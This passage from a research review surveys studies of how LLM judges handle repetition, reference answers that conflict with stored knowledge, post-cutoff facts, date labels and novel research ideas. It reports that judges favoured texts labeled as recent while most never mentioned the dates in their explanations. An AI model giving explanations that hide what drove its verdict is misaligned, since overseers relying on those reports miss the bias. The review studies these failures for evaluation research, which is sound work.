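| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings changed the least, and neither change was statistically significant. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's increase to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama shows a small truth effect, and GPT-5-nano shows none.

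That distinction is useful in psychology but matters less for grading. Qwen rated repeated claims a full point truer on a seven-point scale, and an answer that benefits from repetition scores higher whatever the cause. The distinction would matter for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because a model that rates everything familiar more highly may still give the same verdict on whether a claim is true.

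The experiment also differed from grading in ways that could exaggerate the effect. The models were imitating social media users, who are prone to the effect. A model could have shared or praised the repeated post earlier, and a high truth rating would then be consistent with that earlier response. The experiment also compared five exposures with none, so a single exposure might have had the same effect. The choice of surrounding posts accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings (25%) as the statement itself (24%).

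### Do models accept claims that they expect people to make?

Few developers publish their training text, so it is hard to count how often a model has seen a claim. Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, asked the models instead. They started with 211 false claims about the climate and kept those that each model correctly called false when prompted to act as a fact-checker. They then reworded each claim in six ways that expressed uncertainty, such as adding "may", "if" or a phrase like "it is believed", or turning the claim into a question. After the rewording, the three models stopped calling the claims false about 25% of the time.

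In a separate prompt, each model estimated on a scale from 1 to 100 how frequently people make such a statement. The higher the estimate, the less likely the model was to call the statement false. The last column of the table is calculated for a statement that otherwise has a 25% chance of escaping the label:

| Model | Change in odds per extra point of estimated frequency | Change in odds per 10 points | Chance of not being called false, after 10 extra points |
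|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | × 1.071 | × 1.99 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-v2 16B | × 1.049 | × 1.61 | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | × 1.025 | × 1.28 | 30% |

This fits the idea that models judge frequent claims less strictly, but there is a simpler explanation. Phrases like "it is believed" kept about half of the statements from being labeled "false", far more than most other wordings did. Withholding that label may be correct, since "some people believe the Earth is flat" is true. A model may also estimate that people say such things often. The phrase would then raise both the estimated frequency and the share of statements that escape the label, and frequency itself might have no effect. Van de Sande and colleagues take no position on the right verdict for the reworded claims, and they counted every response other than "false" as an escape, even when the model just repeated the statement.

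The frequency estimates are also the models' own guesses, which may not reflect their training text. Even if the guesses are accurate, the study can't show whether the models reject true claims more often when those claims are rare, because it included no true claims.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Researchers can control how often a model sees a claim by writing the training text themselves. A model might learn the right answer even from text that is mostly wrong if the mistakes vary. Suppose 100 web pages answer a question and only 20 are right. If the other 80 are split evenly among ten different mistakes, each mistake appears on 8 pages, so the right answer is the most common one. If all 80 make the same mistake, that mistake outnumbers the right answer by four to one.

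In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on math problems. Every problem appeared twice in the main dataset, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

The obvious test is to check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but this test is biased. On average, a random error could take 12 forms. A model with no preference might give 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong form, and the correct solution would win every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong forms:

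share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%. With random errors, the largest of the original models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%. On the simpler test, the same model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, which greatly overstates its preference. When the errors followed one rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length, so the model had essentially no preference for correct solutions.

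Smaller models scored below 50% even when the errors were random, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. But on a second dataset, the preference also appeared in models with 12 and 26 million parameters.

Krestnikov first suspected that the share exceeds 50% because of compression, since one rule covers all the correct solutions while a model has to memorize random errors one by one. But in the revised paper, two experiments meant to confirm this did not. Making a false rule longer and harder to store, for instance, did not increase the share of the correct solution. The share did depend on whether the model could predict the error from the problem.

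A further experiment showed this by changing how the training text chose among many possible wrong answers. The choice was either random or determined by a digit in the problem, which a model can learn to look up. The table gives the correct solution's share on new problems:

| Errors in the training text | 418M parameters | 474M | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
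| Many possible errors, chosen by a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.7% |

When the correct solution was compared with only the wrong answer that the rule selects, the 474-million-parameter model still gave it 65.1% of the probability, so the last row doesn't mean that the models preferred the false system. The correct solution's share in that row falls below 50% because the model also gives probability to other errors. Krestnikov couldn't rule out that the model was just less sure of the arithmetic.

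The results for unequal frequencies bear most directly on repetition. When a single false rule produced 60% of the solutions, models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, they preferred it in 90%. But with four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the text, and preferred it to a sampled wrong solution in 76% of pairs. So a large majority of wrong solutions misled the models much more when the errors followed one rule than when they were random.

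Shared errors in ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on in Wikipedia paragraphs, then trained models on an even mix of original and altered text. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. It did worse than the correct solution, which scored 55.6%. Perhaps the correct steps that followed made the error easier to reject, but the experiment didn't test this. These models were also tiny compared with real judges and saw very little besides the prepared text, so they had few other facts to check a consistent falsehood against.

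### What sounds true and what is true

A large model trained on ordinary text has many ways to check a claim against other things it has learned, but it may still judge the claim by how plausible it sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested this with surprising truths, including the Mercury claim, and with common misconceptions.

The researchers used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, from two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Each prompt began with examples in which the true claims sounded true and the false ones sounded false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then gave a claim whose plausibility was misleading, either one of 287 surprising truths (silver conducts electricity better than copper) or one of 277 misconceptions (frogs are reptiles). They then compared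 the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False".

Accuracy rose and fell during training as models switched between answering by truth and answering by plausibility, even though their results on ten common datasets remained stable. Wen and colleagues found similar reversals in their other tests. In one arithmetic test, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 81.7% within about 40 billion tokens of training, a small part of the more than 2 trillion it had trained on by then. They suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text helps determine which one the model uses.

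This suggests that a model may have learned a fact and still not use it when labeling a claim. It doesn't establish that the model was confused about the fact, because the examples in the prompt fit both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true". A model that followed the second rule had misread an ambiguous task. The correct label was also always "True" for the surprising truths and "False" for the misconceptions, so a checkpoint that leaned toward answering "False" would do well on misconceptions but seem to have lost track of surprising truths.

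Developers don't normally use unfinished models as judges, and later training could remove the problem. But some differences between checkpoints persisted. After further training in math, a checkpoint that had done well across the tests scored 36.3% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and one that had done poorly scored 29.8%. The researchers didn't repeat the truth test after that training.

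### Common misconceptions

Fully trained models do well on at least one kind of popular falsehood. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 statements from a book of myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each answered "True" to 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B to 22% and GPT-4o to 24%. In two sets of results from an earlier study, people believed 63% and 51% of the same myths.

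These myths are very common, so models should have done much worse if frequency alone determined what they accept. But corrections are common too, and Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, though they had no access to it. A sentence like "It is a myth that we use only 10% of our brains" repeats the claim but marks it as false, much like the warning signs that reversed the illusory truth effect in people.

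Every statement in the test was supposed to be false, so a model that answered "False" too readily would score very well. A few of the statements are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm. The remaining 8% "myth belief" is only four statements, so some of it may be reasonable disagreement with the answer key.

The models were easier to mislead through the prompt. Koopman and Zuccon had models write a short passage in support of each myth, then included it with the question:

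| Model | Myths believed, no passage | Myths believed, supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

When given a passage that refuted the myth, three of the models believed none of the myths and GPT-4o believed 8%. These passages contained arguments, so the result shows the effect of persuasion, not of repetition alone. The setup is still realistic for a judge, because wrong answers often come with arguments supporting them.

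### When frequency misleads a model

Frequency in training text is most likely to mislead a model when many writers make the same mistake and few correct it. Mistakes that vary from writer to writer do less damage because no single wrong answer dominates, and famous myths do less because their refutations are also well known. Repeating a claim in a prompt raised its truth ratings substantially in GPT-3, Gemma and Qwen but barely or not at all in Llama 3.1 and GPT-5-nano, so the effect on a particular judge is hard to predict without testing that judge.

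The worst case is a new result that overturns an accepted one. The old mistake may be consistent, nearly universal and uncorrected, like the one about Mercury's rotation, so it resembles a false rule that accounts for almost all of the training text. None of these experiments tested a judge on such a result.

Only van de Sande and colleagues came close to testing models as judges, by prompting them to act as fact-checkers. Griffin, Bouleimen, Wen and their colleagues, as well as Koopman and Zuccon, tested whether a model rated or labeled a claim as true. Krestnikov measured only the probabilities of solutions. A model that accepts a myth when asked directly would probably also accept it in someone else's answer, but a grading prompt may lead it to check more carefully. The surprising truths in Wen and colleagues' test are the closest these studies come to unfamiliar but correct answers, but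 the models that labeled them were unfinished.

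## Correct facts the judge has not learned

A developer can give a judge a fact it never learned by including a reference answer or document in the prompt. This evidence may conflict with the judge's stored knowledge. For example, a judge that has learned that Mercury's day lasts 59 Earth days could accept a reference answer of 176 or treat it as a mistake.

### Grading against a swapped reference

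Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts on purpose, with 13 judges and 3,452 factual questions from four datasets. The experiment had five steps:

1. Take a question and its correct answer, such as "Shere Khan" for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.
2. Replace the answer with a wrong one of the same type. In a random swap, this is the answer to some other question (here, "Bing Russell"). In a plausible swap, GPT-5 invents a believable wrong answer.
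3. Keep only swapped answers that the judges themselves consider wrong.
4. Write two full-sentence answers for grading, one that says Shere Khan and one that says Bing Russell.
5. Have the judge grade both answers against the original reference, and then against the swapped one.

The judge should accept whichever answer matches the reference in its prompt, so it only has to compare two names.

Accuracy fell most for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge gave the right verdict with the swapped reference:

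| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accepted the answer that matched the swapped reference | Rejected the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

With the swapped references, GPT-4o rejected most answers, both those that matched the reference and the true ones that didn't. Its overall accuracy was 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B more often made the opposite mistake of accepting answers it should have rejected. It usually accepted answers that matched the reference, but it also accepted a quarter of the true ones.

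GPT-5 is an exception to Lee and colleagues' conclusion that even strong judges are unreliable when a reference contradicts them. It lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset with either kind of swap. On the SciQ random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points and the other eleven judges lost 40 to 60.

The swapped references were false, so the judges were right about the facts. A judge that marks "Bing Russell" wrong doesn't follow its instructions, but it isn't rejecting a true answer. The experiment is still relevant to new facts because a judge may be unable to tell a surprising discovery from an error in the answer key.

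### Which references judges resist

Judges followed plausible references much more often than absurd ones. GPT-4o lost 27 to 49 points on random swaps, depending on the dataset, but only 8 to 22 on plausible ones. Judges also did worse when the swapped-in answer was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. They did better on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change. This suggests that judges override a reference when it strongly conflicts with what they have learned. As with repeated claims, the risk of error is greatest for a new result that overturns an accepted one.

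Lee and colleagues also tested questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference, using the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap between the judge's accuracy with the original reference and with the swapped one almost disappeared. They take this as evidence that stored knowledge causes the failures, since judges can follow a swapped reference when they agree with it.

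The result may also mean that judges can use a reference to grade answers about facts they haven't learned. In these cases, the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, but judges did about equally well with either one. This suggests that not every conflict with a reference makes judges less accurate. Similarly, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models could use a reference to grade questions that they had answered wrongly themselves.

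However, some of these conflicts were mild. For instance, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism". GPT-5 disagreed with the reference on 351 of 1,000 questions from one dataset, probably in part because many of the questions have more than one acceptable answer.

### Prompts meant to prevent the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost when the reference was swapped, averaged over the four datasets:

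| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reason before giving a verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reason several times and take the majority verdict | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The explicit instruction helped somewhat with random swaps, but GPT-4o still lost 24 points. Reasoning roughly halved the loss on plausible swaps and slightly increased it on random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, the model had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one, it wrote that the answer matched the reference, then marked the answer wrong because the real answer was Shere Khan.

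Reasoning doesn't make every judge worse. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B followed swapped references far better than the ordinary version, so training a model to reason may have a different effect from asking an older model to think aloud.

### Passages that contradict memory

The same conflict arises outside grading. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified the answer a model consistently endorsed, then gave it a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer. Some disagreeing passages were plausible and others were absurd, such as one in which the US Navy adopted a torpedo in 1752. They then told the model to answer a multiple-choice question using only the passage.

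The researchers later added GPT-5.2 to the study. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with it. The paper calls this the largest drop of any model, but its detailed results show drops of 36 and 46 points for two Qwen2.5 models. GPT-5.2's drop was therefore not unusually large, but it shows that a newer, stronger model still had the problem.

GPT-5.2 didn't simply prefer its own knowledge. In the reverse task, where it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. A believable new claim can apparently change a model's answer even when the model is told to ignore it.

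Four of the five open models followed the plausible passages more often when the researchers added a rationale. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the passage-only task rose from 70% to 86%. A good argument could therefore help a new result, but an LLM wrote these rationales to support whatever the passage claimed, so a false claim could benefit too.

The study directly tested a judge only once, when GPT-4o graded 50 answers against references. Its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the humans. In one disagreement, the reference answer was that you can treat a toothache at home. The graded answer included this but also repeated a passage recommending motor oil and sandpaper, and GPT-4o marked it wrong.

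Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that this problem may be worse in stronger models. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5 followed swapped references almost perfectly. Matching an answer to a reference may be easier than answering from an absurd passage.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model can't have learned about events after its cutoff, the date its training text ends. If it has to check recent claims from memory, it may reject many true ones. In a test of citation checking on recent papers, *HALLMARK* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 59.5% of genuine citations and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25%. The two models have similar cutoffs, so a later cutoff doesn't explain Pro's lower rate.

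In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on claims from before and after their training cutoffs. For the later claims, they collected 3,995 true statements about events in 2024 and 2025 and kept those that a model got wrong without evidence. They then gave the model accurate evidence and asked again to see whether this corrected its errors.

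The study also separated confident mistakes from gaps in knowledge. A model counted as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time it was asked without evidence. On the older claims, all seven models corrected uncertain mistakes more often than confident ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, corrected 67% of its uncertain mistakes and 41% of its confident ones.

The next table covers only verdicts that the models had been confident about. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct verdict when the researchers gave it false evidence:

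| Model | Corrected a wrong verdict on an older claim | Corrected a wrong verdict on a new claim | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 95% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 91% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 54% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 47% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 28% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 29% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 24% | 49% |

Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini corrected mistakes about new events much more often than mistakes about older claims, which makes sense if they had no firm knowledge to give up. But Gemini and Phi-4 changed their verdicts less often on new claims than on older ones. After reading accurate evidence, these two models still got about three-quarters of the new claims wrong, counting both confident and uncertain mistakes. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a model can reject unfamiliar truths even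 when its prompt contains support for them.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because every new claim was true, so a model that accepts whatever it reads would also score very well. Llama did abandon 70% of its correct verdicts when it was given false evidence. Some of the evidence may also have been too weak to establish a claim, in which case a careful model would have been right not to accept it.

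Cutoffs are also imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within a single model, and the dates that developers announced sometimes differed from the measured ones by months or years. An announced cutoff is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model has seen a claim dated shortly before or after it. All seven models in the fact-checking study are now at least a generation old.

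### When the supplied record is out of date

Evidence in a prompt can also be out of date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 cases in which one Internet Engineering Task Force technical standard replaced another. In each case, they asked which document specified a protocol on a given date, and the answer cited the old one. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence from the abstracts that said one document replaced the other.

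In some versions, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which made those 24 old documents appear to be current. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Record lists the old document as in force | Record lists no replacement | Same "in force" line, labeled an unverified note | Same "in force" line, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
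|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Most older judges did not follow a swapped reference, but these newer ones followed a faulty record even though the documents indicated otherwise. This may be partly because "in force" is easier to believe than "Bing Russell". The judges may also have learned about some of the replacements in training, since several are more than ten years old. The experiment didn't check whether they had, so it mainly shows how judges weigh two kinds of supplied evidence.

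Following the record led judges to accept outdated answers here, but not to reject current ones as invalid. When the answer cited the newer document, each judge called that document replaced or not yet published in at most one of 48 cases. Judges raised other objections to these answers in up to 22 of the 48 cases, but Shah and colleagues suspect that this was because the question used the old document's title.

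Warning that the record might have gaps restored most of the correct detections that three judges had lost. But it also led GPT-5.5 to wrongly flag 8 of 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, compared with none when the record had no warning. Judges may also have more trouble recognizing a replacement that doesn't resemble the old document. Without a record, Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements with nearly the same title as the old document, but only 7 of 15 with a different title.

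Answer keys also go out of date. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, gave three models fresh web evidence for 500 claims that fact-checkers had already labeled. For 57 of the claims, all three models agreed on a verdict that contradicted the label, and the researchers attribute this to old or incomplete evidence in the dataset. A judge that graded against those labels would mark a correct, up-to-date answer wrong.

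But newer evidence can also mislead models. One claim was that the US Surgeon General had *previously* said that masks don't protect the public from the coronavirus. Given fresh evidence that officials later reversed their guidance, all three models called the claim false, even though the reversal didn't change what the Surgeon General had said earlier.

### Answers labeled as recent

Judges can also favor a text just because they are told it is newer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. They gave the texts in each pair made-up dates, 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, then swapped the dates without changing the texts.

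All six judges leaned toward the text labeled 2025. For explanations, the label changed how often the judge chose the first answer by 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, 37 for Llama 3.3 70B and 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A recent date might be a sensible reason to trust a factual explanation, but it's a poor reason to prefer a story. For stories, the shift still ranged from 9 points for Gemini to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

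Four of the six judges never mentioned the dates when explaining their verdicts on factual answers. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% and 57% of those explanations. For stories, no judge mentioned them in more than 5% of explanations. Someone relying on these explanations would therefore miss most of this bias.

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) found a similar preference when models ranked search results. Adding artificial dates to the passages led all seven models to rank those with newer dates higher. The average date in the top half of the list shifted later by 0.3 to 0.4 years for Qwen2.5-72B and by 1.0 to 1.3 years for Llama 3 8B.

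A judge can prefer recent dates and still resist new facts. It can reward a date label without rejecting anything it has learned, because the label doesn't show whether the answer is true. Accepting a new fact, however, may require the judge to reject something it has learned.

A recent date is likely to matter most when the judge has little other reason to choose between two answers. GPT-4o's 30-point shift could mean that it chose the first answer 65% of the time with the 2025 label and 35% of the time with the 1950 label. In that case, the newer label turns even odds between two equally good answers into odds of about 1.86 to 1. If an answer contradicts the judge's stored knowledge and has only a 5% chance of winning, the same multiplier raises that chance to just 9%. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test such answers, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

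## How LLM judges rate new research ideas and papers

New research is hard to grade because it may contradict what the judge has learned, and there is usually no reference answer. Studies have asked whether judges can tell that an idea is new, whether they give it credit for being new, and whether they rate the quality of new work fairly. For example, a judge reading a 1960s paper on Mercury's true rotation could recognize the claim as new and give it top marks for originality, but still recommend rejection because it contradicted the textbooks.

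Most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. LLM judges may behave differently in other fields.

### Telling new ideas from old ones

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, March 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers' novelty ratings differed by at most one point, then converted each paper's average rating to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models rated a short summary of each idea in the test set, with the titles and abstracts of related papers for comparison.

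The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The F1 score for a rating is high only if the judge gives that rating to most of the ideas that deserve it and to few others. The last two rows show the calculated scores for a judge that gives every idea the same rating.

| Judge | Average F1 | F1 for 1 | F1 for 2 | F1 for 3 | F1 for 4 | F1 for 5 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0 | 0.93 |
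| o3 | 16.2 | 0 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 45.0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Always answers 3 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Always answers 4 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 | 1.03 |

GPT-5 did best of the seven models, but no model correctly gave any idea a 1, and none of the four reasoning models correctly gave a 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4. Their errors averaged about one point, which Schopf and Färber describe as modest, but a judge that always answered 3 would have had a smaller average error than any of the models.

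A judge that avoids both ends of the scale gives too little credit to the most original ideas and too much to the least original, so this is not a simple penalty on novelty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the reviewers had read the full papers. The papers were also several years old, so many of the ideas may have been in the models' training data. This could have made original ideas look familiar, but it can't explain why no model rated an unoriginal idea as unoriginal.

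The models' explanations were better than their ratings. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. But GPT-5 also made many points that the reviewers hadn't, and making more points raises the chance of matching theirs.

Judges do better when they only have to separate very original papers from very unoriginal ones. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested six judges on two groups of ICLR 2026 submissions. In the "novel" group, most reviewers had praised the paper's originality and none had disputed it, while in the other group most had disputed it and none had praised it. When the judges labeled one abstract at a time, their average F1 over the two groups ranged from 60.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

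These scores may overstate how well judges recognize novelty. The novel papers also had some of the conference's highest overall ratings, and the others had some of its lowest, so a judge that could recognize good research but not novelty would also have done well.

### Questions that sound novel

A judge may also mistake apparent novelty for real novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (June 2026), Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria compared research questions written by models with questions that real papers had pursued. They used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 questions from 746 computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.

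Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3. For originality, GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.79 and the papers' own questions averaged 2.03. The researchers then asked two experts to compare 50 pairs without knowing who had written which question. The experts judged which question was less obvious:

| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
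|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Neither judge is a GPT model, so self-preference can't explain their choices. But the comparison set the best of five model-written questions against a single question from the authors. If all six questions were equally good and a judge's scores varied at random, with no ties, one of the five would score highest 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weak evidence that it prefers model-written questions in general.

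The experts' preference for the authors' questions is harder to dismiss, because they compared those questions with GPT-5.5's best. However, the two experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs, and they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, given how often each chose each answer. So the results support an overall preference for the authors' questions more strongly than they support the verdict on any single pair.

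The experts complained that many of the model-written questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. When asked directly about this, the judges rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs, even though the models again had five chances.

Their novelty scores didn't reflect this weakness. When Sinhahajari and colleagues changed the writing prompt so that Gemini produced broader questions, the Gemini judge's average originality score for these questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90, the same as its average for the authors' questions.

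A narrow question, such as how a particular method performs on one more dataset, can be new in the sense that nobody has asked it, even if many researchers could easily think of it. The judges may have rewarded this kind of novelty, while the experts looked for questions that few people would have thought to ask.

The questions also came from published papers. An LLM judge whose training data covered a paper might rate its question as less original, while an expert who recognized the question might be impressed by how well the research had turned out.

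### Small changes to the prompt

Even if a judge can recognize novelty, its verdict may depend on how the developer asks. Sternlicht and colleagues started with a prompt that defined novelty and warned against giving credit for trivial changes, then altered one part of the setup at a time. The table shows the effect on average F1 when judges labeled one human-written idea at a time. F1 changes of more than 4 points are statistically significant.

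| Judge | Original setup | No warning about trivial changes | Five related abstracts added | Less reasoning | Idea as a structured plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | +1.7 | +5.8 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | −6.7 | −0.3 | −6.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | −6.0 | −2.4 | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | +7.1 | +2.3 | −0.4 | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | +10.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | −3.1 |

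The same change helped one judge and hurt another. Removing the warning, for instance, made GPT-5.4 more accurate and Claude Opus 4.6 less accurate.

Changing the prompt had the largest effect when judges compared a novel human idea with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated. One prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another didn't mention reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties counted as failures, so some of these changes may have been from a correct choice to a tie.

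The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the human idea in its pair. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had gotten wrong, and chose the human idea every time. Even if the assumption is wrong for some pairs, the instability still shows that some verdicts are wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

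Giving judges related papers improved novelty ratings for only some of the judges. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the added papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had agreed with reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After seeing separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

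This is a serious problem because much new research combines known parts in new ways, and finding those parts in earlier papers doesn't show that anyone has combined them. The opposite happened in another case, where a judge first described an idea as a broad combination of known components, then called it novel because none of the papers it had been given contained the whole combination.

### Papers that break with earlier work

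A judge that is easily impressed by novel-sounding ideas might still give low scores to papers that change the direction of a field. One way to identify such papers is the disruption index, which uses later citations:

D = (f − b) / (f + b + k)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that of 100 later papers, 30 cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references. Then D = (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2, which suggests that the paper is starting to replace the work it was built on. If instead 10 cited only the new paper and 30 cited both, D would be −0.2, which suggests that the paper extends that work.

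In December 2025, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared scores from human reviewers and open-weight LLMs with what happened to papers after publication. These are the correlations:

| Measure | Human scores | LLM scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | −0.09 | −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the most negative |
| Novelty of the combination of references | −0.10 | About 0.04 to 0.10 for most models |
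| Conventionality of the references | −0.13 | About 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b |

Both humans and LLMs tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers. The tendency was stronger for gpt-oss-120b but still weak, since a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. The difference from humans is also uncertain. In a later test on the same dataset, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b's scores on 339 papers, and with that many papers each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05.

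The novelty row seems to contradict the first row, possibly because its sign is misleading. In the usual version of this measure, a lower number means a more unusual combination of references. If Akella and colleagues correlated scores with the raw numbers, the LLMs preferred more ordinary combinations and the humans preferred more unusual ones. This would explain why novelty and conventionality have the same sign within each group, even though they sound like opposites.

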